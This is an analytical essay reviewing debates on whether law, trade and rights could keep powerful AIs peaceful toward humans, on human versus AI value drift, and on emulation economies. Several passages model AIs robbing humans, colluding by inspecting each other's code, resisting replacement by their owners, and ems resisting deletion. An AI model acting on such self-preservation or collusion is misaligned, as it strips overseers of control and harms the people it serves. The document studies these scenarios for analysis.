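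Horses had neither property nor legal rights. A horse that owned its field could have kept living there after the car arrived, but only if people respected its title. Savings also depend on the law. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century. But if there is a 2% chance each year that the law stops protecting the account, the savings have only a 13% chance of lasting that long.

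Hanson added that the danger of being outbid can be worse when others resemble you. If you want a house by the sea, you are better off if your rich neighbors prefer the mountains. This argument is less reassuring about AIs with strange goals, because an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to find prime numbers would both use land, energy and metal that people also need.

Hanson thought that war and theft had declined because people had learned to coordinate on a large scale, mostly by making commitments and monitoring important acts. He thought empathy with distant foreigners had contributed little. He granted that the decline might not continue, but saw this as a reason to improve those methods rather than to exterminate a potential rival first. Until somebody gave a particular reason to fear robots more than other foreigners, he thought people should treat robots with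 caution and expect to gain from trading with them.

Readers took Hanson to mean that robots' values were harmless or irrelevant. On 6 April he added a note saying that he had claimed neither. He thought that robots could be dangerous and that their values made some difference, but that worrying about how much those values differed overall from human ones distracted people from better precautions. He recommended that humans and robots live mixed together, so that many natural alliances would include both, and that they use the same or similar institutions, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible.

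This claim is weaker than the post's title suggests. Hanson still ranked peace well above values, but he now said explicitly that values matter to some degree. How much they matter depends on whether AIs would have reason to keep using the institutions he recommended.

### Chalmers replies

Hanson developed the argument in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a journal commentary on Chalmers's paper. He now compared AIs to younger generations instead of foreigners. Older people have always had reason to fear that the young will take their resources or abandon their customs. In market economies, they save during their most productive years and live on the savings when they are weaker. Younger people who are not their relatives usually respect those savings, although inflation, fraud and taxes can reduce them.

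In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. People could save for a time when machines had overtaken them, and could leave money to descendants who agreed to keep certain old loyalties. If such contracts were part of everyday law, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of weakening every other contract they relied on. Hanson conceded that this was not guaranteed to work in every scenario, but he thought it much easier and safer than trying to prove that neither an AI nor any successor it might build would ever have bad values. He also noted in the journal that courts enforced few bequests of this kind, because people dislike letting the dead control the living.

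A reader of the blog version described how humans might lose everything without anyone breaking the law. Oxygen rusts metal and feeds fires, so 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove it from the air. They could offer to support everyone already alive who needs oxygen and charge newcomers the market rate. Ten billion humans would have 0.01% of the votes, and their children would have to pay to breathe. The reader added that hyperinflation could wipe out people's savings. Hanson had mentioned the danger of being outvoted in 2009, and honoring existing contracts does little to reduce it.

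In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers objected that the old and the young are much more equal in power than humans and advanced AIs would be. People might not be able to pay AIs enough to make cooperation their best option, and AIs might have little incentive to respect human law. He argued that both problems depend heavily on the AIs' values. He cited the history of indigenous peoples and their invaders as a sign that even humans with similar motives may not respect each other's laws. Hanson's approach would therefore still require people to keep AI values within some acceptable range.

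In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson answered that such a large gap in power made sense only if one machine suddenly took over. Otherwise history might speed up, with as much change in the next 300 years as in the last 100,000. People living many generations apart have always differed enormously in power, but neighboring generations have been roughly equal, and that has been enough to keep their conflicts manageable. Hanson saw no reason for this to change because generations came faster.

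Hanson considered the objection that many more generations would now be alive at once. He imagined that the industrial revolution had never happened, and that people could preserve their brains in plastic for revival long afterwards. He did not think everyone would suddenly need to control the values of all their descendants if a tiny fraction of each generation woke up during the next thousand generations.

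The example of revived ancestors works better for society than for the ancestors. A later generation could easily manage its conflict with a few of them by ignoring their claims. Biological humans might be in the same position, alive among the great-grandchildren of the first AIs, and Hanson wrote that people have weak incentives to respect distant ancestors' wishes. A chain of fair bargains between neighboring generations doesn't oblige the last one to look after the first. Hanson also granted that in some scenarios people now should care about their descendants' values. He wanted Chalmers to say whether he had a foom in mind and, if not, why the same fears applied without one.

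### Rules are easier to check

Katja Grace wrote two replies to Hanson's argument about law. In one, she pointed out that "shared values" could mean two things. If you and a robot both want pleasure, but each of you wants only your own, your similar tastes do not help you much. The people Hanson was criticizing wanted an AI that wants you to have pleasure. Grace thought such an AI would in principle be far better than one that only traded with you. She compared the benefit of trading with the world economy to that of having the whole world economy devoted above all to pleasing you.

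Even so, Grace thought law would get more attention than values, and that it should. People cannot predict what a greater intelligence will do, just as you may know that a chess grandmaster will beat you without knowing any of the moves in advance. It is therefore hard to tell whether an AI has the values its makers promised, since you cannot work out how an AI with those values would behave. It is much easier to see whether it has broken a simple rule. Grace gave the example of being pushed in front of a train by a utilitarian, someone who aims at the greatest total good. You would have to redo all the utilitarian's calculations to know whether they pushed you for the greater good or just to get rid of you.

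The AI's programmers may be confident about what they put into it, but most people will not build it themselves and will have to trust the programmers' honesty and skill. Grace thought we treat companies in a similar way. A firm hired to make cheap red paint may pollute a river, because nobody paid it to care about clean water. The public cannot tell whether the firm strikes the best balance between workers' needs and profits, but an inspector can check, with some effort, whether workers get proper toilet breaks.

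This is also a fair answer to the reader who wanted law-abiding robots to have other good values. Those values would help, but outsiders could not easily check for them. The paint firm also illustrates a weakness of rules, since a clever organization can do a lot of harm before anyone thinks to forbid it. Grace limited her conclusion to a world where AI improves gradually and no single agent becomes more powerful than the rest of society. She agreed that values would probably matter most if the first powerful AI took control almost immediately.

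### When it pays to take a human's property

Grace's other reply asks why powerful AIs would obey a law that protects the weak. She had doubted that they would, and wrote that she had "changed my mind somewhat". At first glance, an AI with the power to take a person's property gains by doing so if:

V − C > P

V is the value of the property to the AI, C is the cost of taking it, and P is the value of whatever the person would have produced with it. Suppose, for illustration, that the property is a workshop in which its owner produces 40 units of value:

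| Situation | V | C | V − C | P | Does taking it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI would use the workshop somewhat better than its owner | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 | No |
| The AI would use it much better | 100 | 30 | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| The same AI faces a 20% chance of a penalty of 500 | 100 | 130 | −30 | 40 | No |
| A far more capable AI faces the same penalty | 1,000 | 130 | 870 | 40 | Yes |

Without law, the owner's safety ends soon after the AI becomes the better worker, as Grace noted. A penalty restores that safety by adding 0.2 × 500 = 100 to the cost of theft. But a fixed penalty no longer deters theft once the AI can produce enough with the workshop. The penalty would have to grow as AIs become richer, as the loss of their own property and trading partners would.

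Grace argued that law can protect weak humans from strong AIs because the simple calculation considers only one AI and one person. She described law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in a smaller conflict. A strong robot that robbed a weak human would therefore face a coalition much stronger than itself. The arrangement lasts unless members holding most of the power agree to make an exception. She gave two reasons why such an agreement would be hard to reach, even for creatures without human feelings.

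One obstacle is that plotters have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting them. If each of ten recruits independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, it has about a 60% chance of staying secret. With a hundred recruits, the chance is about 0.6%.

The other is the fear of becoming the next victim. Suppose that an AI owns 100 units and would gain 1 more by robbing humans. If a successful robbery raises the chance that a later majority will take everything the AI owns by more than one percentage point, the AI should expect to lose more than it gains by joining. This supports what Hanson wrote in 2008 about ancients with modest property, because the less humans own, the less there is to gain by robbing them.

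Grace was less sure how much law depends on human compassion and conformity. Most people would not rob the elderly even if they could do it safely, so the fact that nobody does is weak evidence about the effect of law. She suggested looking at groups that many people would happily rob, such as hated minorities, criminals and some foreigners. Societies have often treated these groups terribly. She thought they still fared much better than they would have without law, but said she had not looked into this extensively.

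Grace saw the main danger in an obvious line between humans and machines. Such a line lets each AI guess which side the others will join, so the AIs have much less need for risky plotting. It also lets them tell themselves that humans are a special case, so that robbing humans sets no precedent for robbing AIs. Grace therefore hoped for a wide variety of robots, including mixtures of robot and human, and thought it would be terrible to give humans and robots separate laws. Hanson gave the same advice in April, but Grace explained more clearly why it might work.

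Yudkowsky's 2008 comment could undermine both of Grace's reasons. AIs that can read one another's code might identify safe recruits before telling them anything. They might also prove to each other that they will rob only biological humans, who are easy to tell apart from machines. But AIs could also use this ability to support the law, by proving that they would defend anyone under attack. Grace's argument shows that indifferent AIs could have good reasons to protect people. Whether they would have such reasons depends on how much each AI needs the law to protect it from other AIs, and on whether an exception for humans would weaken that protection.

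### Rights for AIs as protection for humans

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs also have reason to keep the peace because they can gain from humans. They start from the fact that an AI is currently its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, so the AI has a reason to resist and the company has a reason to act first. Their model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

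Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce billions of ordinary bargains. People might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain makes both sides a little richer, so both would lose by a war that ended the trade.

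The effect is easier to see with invented payoffs:

| Outcome | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 each | 10 each |
| One attacks and the other stays peaceful | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking is better in every case, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. With trade, peace is the best response to peace, although attack is still the best response to attack. If g is the payoff from peaceful trade and p is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, then peace is the better choice when:

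g × p > 5 × p + 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1 / (g − 4), provided g is above 4

When g is 10, an AI should stay peaceful if it thinks the chance that humans will do the same is above about 17%. When g is 6, that chance must be above 50%. When g is below 5, attacking is always better. Peace therefore depends on how much each side trusts the other and how much they gain from trading.

Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that law is irrelevant because sensible parties would cooperate without it. They answer that judges are unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the AI is property under written law, and that companies will not give obsolete systems bank accounts unless they have to. Legal rights would also give AIs evidence that humans intended to cooperate, which matters when each side would attack only if it expected the other to. An AI that expects its owner to switch it off has little to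 fear from punishment, but if it owns something, a court can fine it.

They argue that giving AIs only a right not to be switched off would not be enough. Such a right mostly benefits AIs at humans' expense, so AIs might expect humans to take it away later. A right to trade is more credible because humans would lose by abolishing it.

The scheme works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns 1,000 from an hour of research and can repair a server in an hour, while a person would need ten hours. The AI still gains by paying a person anything less than 1,000 to do the repair.

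That person also needs food, land and energy for those ten hours. If the AI could earn 200 with those resources, it does better to leave the person alone and pay for the repair, but if it could earn 2,000, it does better to take the resources and repair the server itself. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires that AIs be short of something that human workers use little of. They concede that private rights "will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out".

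Hanson expected the law to protect human retirees even after they had nothing left to sell, so AIs' reason for upholding it cannot be trade with humans. The law would protect the retirees only if AIs needed their own property to be secure from one another and believed that robbing the retirees would endanger that security.

Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs some rights that people have, including privacy and the freedom to reproduce or improve themselves. Unlimited copying is a particular danger because an AI could easily coordinate with its copies. Such copying would also weaken Grace's argument about secrecy, since a million copies of one AI might all join a plot without any informing on the rest. But a ban on copying only for AIs would add to the formal differences in treatment that Hanson and Grace hoped to minimize.

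## Whether human values differ and drift as much as AI values would

Even if law kept people safe beside AIs, the AIs might still run most of the world according to their own tastes. Hanson's answer to anyone troubled by this is that our descendants would do the same. In 2008 he expected human values to keep changing indefinitely, and in 2025 he objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning would condemn any descendants who changed, human ones included. With its steps written out, the comparison becomes the parity argument:

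1. Our descendants' values will differ greatly from ours, even if nobody builds an AI.
2. We do not call that a catastrophe.
3. AI values need differ from ours no more than our descendants' values will, in the ways that count.
4. So different values in AIs are no catastrophe either.

Hardly anyone in these debates denied that values would change. People who rejected the conclusion argued either that drift among humans could also be a catastrophe, or that humans share machinery that AIs lack, so our descendants' values would stay much closer to ours than AIs' values would.

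LucasSloan, a commenter on Goetz's *Only Humans Can Have Human Values* (2010), had no special trust in human descendants. If people who enjoyed torturing toddlers happened to leave the most offspring, LucasSloan argued, later humans would enjoy it too. To prevent that, LucasSloan was "perfectly happy constraining future intelligences", even if they were descended from humans.

Yudkowsky relied more on what humans have in common. In his 2008 posts on metaethics, he called it an extreme step to tell another person "We have nothing to argue about". He wrote that even a psychopath shares a moral framework with everyone else if, when fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that cured the condition. He allowed that some psychopaths might refuse the pill, but he thought people should reserve that statement for paperclip maximizers.

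The claim that we don't call human drift a catastrophe is also open to objection, since people are calm about past changes partly because they hold the values those changes produced. Goetz suspected that the ancients would find today's peaceful, forgiving men as nauseating as he would find a future in which ordinary people loved postmodern art.

### Drift or learning

Goetz argued that disapproval of violence, slavery and racism is a minority opinion in human history. In the *Iliad*, Hector hopes his son will kill a man and carry home his bloodstained armor. Goetz considered the growth of tolerance and empathy the most noticeable change in values in history. This makes them the least constant human values, even though modern people treat them as the foundation of everything else.

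Some readers thought the same history showed people learning something about right and wrong. One cited the British campaign against slavery, which began when most of the country saw nothing wrong with the trade. At the time, a slave-ship captain who later became a leading abolitionist was trying to improve his morals by giving up swearing. Another pointed out that people changed their minds after seeing a diagram of a slave ship, as they might after learning any other fact.

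If people who turned against slavery had always cared about suffering but hadn't known how much of it a slave ship contained, their terminal values may not have changed, a possibility Yudkowsky had already allowed for in 2007. In that case, the history of abolition would be poor evidence that people can tolerate large changes in what they ultimately want.

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the example of the ancient Greeks programming a powerful AI. If they gave it their own values permanently, they would doom everyone who came later. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to avoid this, and its supporters can welcome enormous changes in values if people would have endorsed them after learning more.

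That weakens the parity argument considerably. People most easily accept changes that look like learning, so the comparison is reassuring only if AI values would also differ from ours in ways we would come to endorse. Hanson supported the third premise by arguing that joy and happiness are probably common among minds. Many AIs would qualify if joy is what counts, but joy alone is not enough if value is fragile.

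### Can human values leave humans?

Goetz mainly argued that nobody can put human values into an AI because the task is not well defined. He wrote that philosophers tend to treat minds like geometry, with values as fixed statements and reasoning as a way to derive results from them. He thought no real brain separates the two so cleanly.

Goetz's best example is a story he had heard in a recorded lecture. A psychology professor used to pace back and forth while teaching a class on conditioning. His students agreed to lean forward when he moved to the left of the room and to look bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving entire lectures from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. Goetz thought there was no right answer as to whether the professor had a bias towards the left, a preference for attentive students, or a preference that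 turned into a bias once the next class arrived.

He concluded that a value consists of knowledge, ways of thinking and an environment together, so changing any of them produces a different value. Our intuitions don't help, because they are inconsistent. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because it leads to children, but few people think couples who use contraception are making a mistake. By the same reasoning, a taste for sugar and fat is a true human value even when it ruins people's health. If people fear anything shaped like a snake, and the world fills up with friendly robot snakes, hating the robots is a human value too.

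Goetz argued that if absolute values exist, an AI should follow them and ignore human ones. If none exist, he argued, human values have no definite meaning outside human brains and human surroundings, and the only reliable way to make something that has them is to make more humans.

A commenter called wuwei saw no difficulty in the examples. People can value both the taste of sugar and their health, and they can put health first or drink diet soda. Michael Vassar, another commenter, wrote that a Friendly AI should like us to experience sugary tastes, rather than like those tastes itself. Goetz had been thinking of AIs that hold human values as their own, and he found Vassar's alternative depressing. An AI that controlled the universe to keep people supplied with sugar, salt and fat would, he wrote, turn it into "a rest home for humans". LucasSloan asked why an AI maximizing what humans want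 would build a rest home if humans would hate it.

Hanson joined this discussion briefly, writing that a key hard problem is deciding which of the features we like about ourselves should endure. He said some seem "hopelessly provincial" and others more universally good, and asked how anyone could judge this systematically. In his posts on law from the same period, he treated differences in values as a distraction, but here he agreed that some human features might be worth preserving and that nobody had a method for choosing them.

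Goetz's argument applies to people as well as machines. Moving from a farming village to a city changes a person's environment, and Goetz thought that most ethical disputes today come from stretching old values to fit new surroundings. To that extent he supports the parity argument. But he also wrote that the number of value systems consistent with human values grows as an agent and its environment become less like the human case. An AI differs from us in its construction as well as its surroundings, so by his reasoning its values could develop in more ways that we would dislike.

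He was less worried about this than Yudkowsky because he trusted evolution more than planning. In the comments he called paperclip maximizers an evolutionary dead end, like people who do nothing but stimulate their own pleasure centers, and he thought one could arise only if a single dominant AI went wrong. Vassar replied that the two cases are very different, because someone absorbed in pleasure ignores the outside world, while a paperclip maximizer would study it closely and gather all the resources it could before making any paperclips. Until then, he argued, it could compete as well as anything else.

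### A longer yacht than the neighbors'

Goetz argued in another 2010 post that humans already differ as much as values can differ. His evidence came from the autobiographies of people in the film industry. Some of these people wanted a thing for its own sake, such as a beautiful old car to enjoy in private. Others wanted a yacht longer than everyone else's and didn't care about its actual size.

He called wants of the yacht kind positional, because what matters is rank. An AI that can make anything could give everyone a Rolls-Royce, but it cannot put everyone at the top. If n people rank themselves from 1 to n, their average rank is always:

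(1 + 2 + … + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2

Whoever moves up pushes somebody else down. Goetz compared the two kinds of want to two sums that look alike:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit

He thought the most important feature of a value, for a Friendly AI, is whether everyone who holds it can satisfy it at the same time. By that measure, a human wish that everyone can satisfy is more like a similar wish held by a gas cloud near a distant star than like another human's desire for rank.

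Readers proposed ways around the problem. One pointed out that there are many contests, so the owner of the second-best collection of Fabergé eggs can decide that roses matter more. Another suggested giving every human a volcano lair and two dozen artificial companions of lower status, which would put all humans in the top 5%. A third proposed dividing the universe into equal parts, running each according to one person's wishes and letting the parts trade. Others doubted the evidence, since people who become celebrities may care about status far more than most people do.

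Goetz showed that human values can conflict as badly as any others, but not that they are as different from one another, so his post establishes less than he claimed. Two people who both want to be first have the same kind of value and will still fight, while someone who loves cars and someone who loves gardens can live peacefully as neighbors. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a person obsessed with rank still needs other people to impress.

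### Wants that keep growing

Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) argues that complex values can produce a simple future. LessWrong readers often assumed that an AI with the full complexity of human values would create an equally complex future. Dai's counterexample is an alien with all the values of a typical human plus a wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel nothing but pleasure. The alien cares about this far more than anything else, but it behaves almost exactly like a human while it has no way to do it. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very simple.

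Dai thought that people might resemble the alien. Anyone who owned a galaxy could easily satisfy most human wants, such as hunger. If only a few wants keep growing with the resources available, those few will determine what most of the universe looks like. An AI might then need only those few values, which would be easier to specify than the full set. Dai added that this works only if values add together rather than multiply. Dai hesitated to publish the post because people might use it as an excuse to reduce morality to one great principle.

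One reader objected that filling a universe with orgasmium would require enormously complex technology, so the outcome would not be simple. Another answered that in human morality, the complexity that matters is that of conscious minds and their societies, not that of unconscious machinery.

An example with invented numbers shows why Dai's point matters for comparing people with AIs. Anna and Ben both want everyone to be alive, fed and free. The first 10 units of resources spent on this are each worth 100 points to both of them, and after that nobody needs any more. Anna also wants cathedrals and Ben wants forests. Each unit spent on these is worth one point to the person who wants them, with no limit, and nothing to the other.

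| Resources | Who decides | Anna's score | Share of Anna's best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ben | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | Ben | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Each decides for half | about 501,000 | about 50% |
| 1,000,000 | A paperclip maximizer | 0 | 0% |

With 10 units, nobody could tell Anna and Ben apart. With a million, Ben spends 99.999% of the universe on something that means nothing to Anna, so in percentage terms he is nearly as bad for her as the paperclip maximizer. But in Ben's universe everyone is alive, fed and free. Anna has lost nearly everything if she compares this with the best future she can imagine, but not if she compares it with being dead.

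### When one human runs everything

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on the fragility of value thought it relied heavily on humans being psychologically alike, when they vary a lot. A future built from a weighted sum of everybody's morals might therefore be horrifying, the reader argued, though better than a galaxy of paperclips. The reader expected some to say that the horror would pass once we understood that future, but intended to stay horrified "for as long as I damn well please". The reply was that this would probably not be very long, and that a human brain cannot judge something as large as the whole future.

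Elsewhere in the same comments, one participant wanted to eliminate people's need for an enemy to hate. Shulman asked whether that included giving up special care for family, friends and lovers. Another commenter emphatically said yes, arguing that family is a matter of chance and that falling in love changes a person's values without their permission. This commenter would have chosen a future without romantic love, which many people would consider badly damaged.

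Fifteen years later, Carlsmith (2024) developed the problem into a systematic challenge in *An even deeper atheism*. He started with extremal Goodhart, the best general reason he knew for believing that value is fragile. Suppose an agent's values are slightly wrong but agree with the true ones in every familiar situation. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger range of possibilities, where the two sets of values may disagree. The world that scores highest by the wrong values may then be no better by the true ones than a random arrangement of matter.

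Carlsmith noticed that this reasoning doesn't depend on machines, so it should apply between humans too. Some of his friends would be content with a perfect experience repeated forever, or with a simulation that gave them wonderful experiences and no contact with reality. Yudkowsky had used both as examples of futures that have lost their value. If these friends would still hold these views after reflection, Yudkowsky should regard them as something like paperclip maximizers.

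Other examples involve people who are even more alike. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, read the same blogs and agree about most practical questions. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. The classical utilitarians could then disagree about which kind of pleasure is best. Carlsmith quoted Alexander's comparison of this divergence to the trains around San Francisco. Every line follows the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger can take any train that far, but after that one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs.

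Carlsmith also compared people with the AIs that worried Soares. Soares expected the first artificial minds to have a tangle of conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on accidents in how they resolved those conflicts. Yudkowsky had added that reality corrects false beliefs but not a choice of goals. Carlsmith asked which part of this is untrue of humans, since they too have conflicting drives and, if there are no moral facts to discover, nothing outside them guides their reflection either.

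The reasoning becomes absurd when followed to the end. If small differences in values are fatal, a person can't safely trust the future to anyone else, or even to themselves next week, after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith's point was that anyone who trusts other people with the future needs either to weaken the argument for fragility or to add some fact about humans that prevents this conclusion. He did not hold the absurd view himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thought that a great many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips.

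### Facts that might stop the slide

One possibility is that people would agree about values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith called this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", but there is some evidence for it. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms* mentions that human brains are very similar, and that people have already come to agree about a lot of morality in conditions far from those in which they evolved. It also says that much of what people want concerns their own lives, so in a large universe they can often let one another differ.

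In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), Alexander replied to a blogger called Ozy, who felt like "an incomprehensible moral mutant" from a conservative's point of view and did not believe conservatives were working towards the same goals. As the title suggests, Alexander thought such differences were shallower than they seem. On the other side, a LessWrong participant argued that many people oppose gay marriage because they directly value its not happening, rather than because they mispredict its effects.

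The evidence suggests that people's values start much closer to one another than to those of an arbitrary machine. It doesn't settle how much people would agree after centuries of reflection, which nobody has been able to observe. How similar values need to be depends on how hard somebody eventually optimizes for them.

More promisingly, people care about what other people want. One of Carlsmith's readers argued that this concern keeps their values from diverging at the extremes. If Anna wants cathedrals and Ben wants her to get what she wants, he will build some even if he doesn't like them. An AI could in principle have the same concern for people, but its makers would have to give it that concern.

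Another reader described a world in which everyone wants tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. By Carlsmith's test, these people are all paperclip maximizers to one another, but they could still agree to build an AI that feeds everybody. For many purposes, people only need their values to be included and don't need to be in control.

Carlsmith put most weight on the balance of power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one has absolute power over everyone else. He warned that distributing power is not enough. If the powerful are all indifferent to us, we should expect them to treat us badly, so good values need enough power behind them to survive.

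A reader asked whether this argument would also count against human births, since every newborn is another person with different values and a share of the power. The reader thought few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion for that reason, and that the same could hold for a world of 80 billion in which 90% were AIs of roughly human ability, provided the AIs were not warlike and did not unite against humans. Another reader replied that ordinary people care about one another for their own sake. Perhaps 1% do not, and they already do considerable damage, so this reader thought a population that was 90% like them would be a disaster.

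These arguments show that three beliefs are hard to reconcile: that any small difference in values ruins a fully optimized future, that humans differ a little, and that a future run by some other human would be fine. They do not refute the fragility thesis, because Yudkowsky's essay relies only on a weaker version of the first belief. He said that some losses would be fatal, never that all would. Under that version, a human who would discard consciousness or contact with reality is dangerous in the same way as an AI that would, but a human who merely prefers forests is not. The worry therefore extends to some humans, mainly if one of them could take control of everything.

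It also means that someone who accepts the parity argument, that human and AI drift are alike, could conclude either that neither is alarming or that both are. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know how bad human drift could be, and Hanson has changed his view on that.

### Hanson's alarm about human culture

As Carlsmith discussed it in January 2024, Hanson's criticism was that people who fear AI are "othering" it, treating it as an alien group, and want too much control over the values that will steer the future. When Yudkowsky says that AIs' values are too different for us to trust them with that future, Hanson asks whether the same isn't true of future humans by default. On this view, much of the fear of AI is ordinary partiality toward one's own side and against strangers who do not exist yet. Hanson had made a similar complaint in 2010 about an obsession with the values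 of foreigners. Carlsmith found parts of the criticism implausible, but thought it pointed to a real discomfort.

In April 2024 Hanson published his own warning, "Beware Cultural Drift", in the magazine Quillette. He argued that the world once had many small cultures, and that war, famine and disease eliminated those whose customs served them badly. A few huge cultures have now replaced most of them, and these change quickly and seldom die. With so little variety and such weak selection, in his view, a culture's deepest norms can drift until they no longer help the society survive.

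Hanson's leading example was the fall in birth rates. If women have 1.4 children on average and a stable population needs about 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations less than 2% of the original number remain. He thought that small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, might eventually replace the modern world's culture.

In 2008 Hanson could imagine ems becoming casual about death and did not find it terrible. His later position seems very different, but both rest on his trust in competition. In "Two Visions Of Heritage" he trusted the accumulated heritage because competition had produced and tested it. He is calm about changes that competition selects and alarmed about changes that it no longer checks. In 2025 he could therefore defend descendants who change, including AIs, while still worrying that human culture was changing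 in a self-destructive way.

The combination is consistent, but Hanson can no longer say without qualification that large changes in human values are nothing to fear. Yudkowsky asked him in 2008 whether any change would strike him as an overwhelming disaster, and he now has an example. By his test, though, a gentle, contented society that has too few children would be a disaster, but a paperclip maximizer that outcompeted everyone would not.

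Hanson could correctly reply that a society that disappears cannot protect anything it values. But survival does not guarantee the other things people care about, as Yudkowsky's examples of minds with one thing missing were meant to show, so the spread of a value is weak evidence that we should be glad of it.

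## What competition would do to the values of emulations

Hanson is calm about changes in values that competition selects, so it matters which values it would select. Fourteen years before he debated Yudkowsky, he predicted in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) that cheap copying of ems would make evolution "once again a powerful force in human history", and that the minds who came to dominate would value life even when it was hard or short.

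### How copying lowers wages

Hanson, who called ems "uploads" in 1994, imagined one who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her possessions, spouse or job, but it could earn fees as a lawyer and repay a loan for its brain and body. If she thinks the copy would find that life worth living, she may well agree. The same reasoning applies to the next offer, so she keeps agreeing until fees fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

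Suppose legal work pays $200 a day and an em's hardware costs $20 a day to rent. One lawyer will make copies as long as each can earn at least $100 a day, and another as long as each can earn at least $30. Both make copies at first, and the extra lawyers push fees down. At $100 the first lawyer stops, but the second continues until the fee is $30. If a third would accept $22, its copies push the fee below what the second will accept. Pay ends up close to a subsistence wage, which for an em is mainly the rent of its hardware.

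Wages would fall even if most ems refused to copy themselves on these terms. A few willing ems would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. If no em had learned a particular trade, an investor could lend one copy the cost of training and then make more copies of it once it was trained. Hanson thought that if the earliest uploads had a strong head start, billions of copies of a few dozen people might do almost all the work.

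Humans have escaped this trap for a few centuries because their economies have grown faster than their populations could, but ems could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them.

Hanson still expected total wealth to rise, and thought most humans could be better off if they owned shares in the firms that lent money to uploads. He advised readers to diversify their savings, and suggested that anyone hoping to be among the few heavily copied uploads ask, "How much do you value life when it is hard and alien?"

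In "Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November 2008, Hanson described how an economy of emulations might begin. In his scenario, dozens of groups try to make an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. The leader is probably no more than a year ahead, and somebody starts selling ems when they cost less than the wages of some profession. The ems might be slaves, debtors or free minds who rent their bodies. Hanson preferred free ems but thought his conclusions did not depend much on which they were. The post called them "bots", and he and Yudkowsky settled on "ems" in the comments.

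### Small differences over many rounds

As wages fall, the lineages that grow are those whose members do good work for little pay. Even a slight advantage matters if it lasts. As an illustration, take two lineages of equal size, one growing 10% a round and the other 9%. After n rounds the first outnumbers the second by (1.10/1.09)ⁿ to 1:

| Rounds | Members of the faster lineage for each member of the slower |
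|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 96 |
| 1,000 | about 9,250 |

Five hundred rounds take 12,500 years at 25 years per human generation, but less than ten years if ems complete a round in a week. This can happen even if the lineages stop growing, because the same ratio applies to their shares of a fixed stock of hardware.

Hanson expected selection to favor whatever gave a lineage of ems the best long-term return on its investments. Ems who copied themselves as much as possible would run out of money. Ems would therefore give up "frills" that did not pay for themselves, but keep any leisure that made them more productive. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with extreme and pliable values. He thought the wish to have children might be the hardest human value to change, but children would be a poor investment when anyone could copy a trained adult.

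A commenter on Yudkowsky's "Singletons Rule OK" doubted that there would be time for much evolution, because it takes few doublings to fill the universe. If there are about 10²² stars within reach, one colony per star takes only 73 doublings. A lineage that doubled each time would then outnumber one that grew by 99% each time by only 1.4 to 1. But this calculation covers only selection during expansion. Selection also happens when ems lose their hardware to better workers, even if the population colonizes nothing, and Shulman was worried about those losses.

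### Would ems accept eviction?

In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" (23 November 2008), Shulman imagined millions of programmers living on one of Google's server farms, all copies of a woman named Alice and all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, trained in the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices earn only enough to exist, so they cannot pay for thousands of hours of retraining. They know Google will soon evict them, which means deleting them.

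Shulman asked whether the Alices would submit peacefully. They might turn to politics or violence instead, and they would have many potential allies, since most other ems could expect the same treatment before long. The ems would also have the numbers, the abilities and perhaps the weapons, while the hardware's legal owners would have little besides their title to it.

He concluded that Hanson faced a dilemma. If ems resist eviction, they will probably take the owners' wealth, including the shares meant to support biological humans. If somebody can control ems so well that whole lineages submit to deletion, a government or company could use the same control to build an obedient em population and create a singleton.

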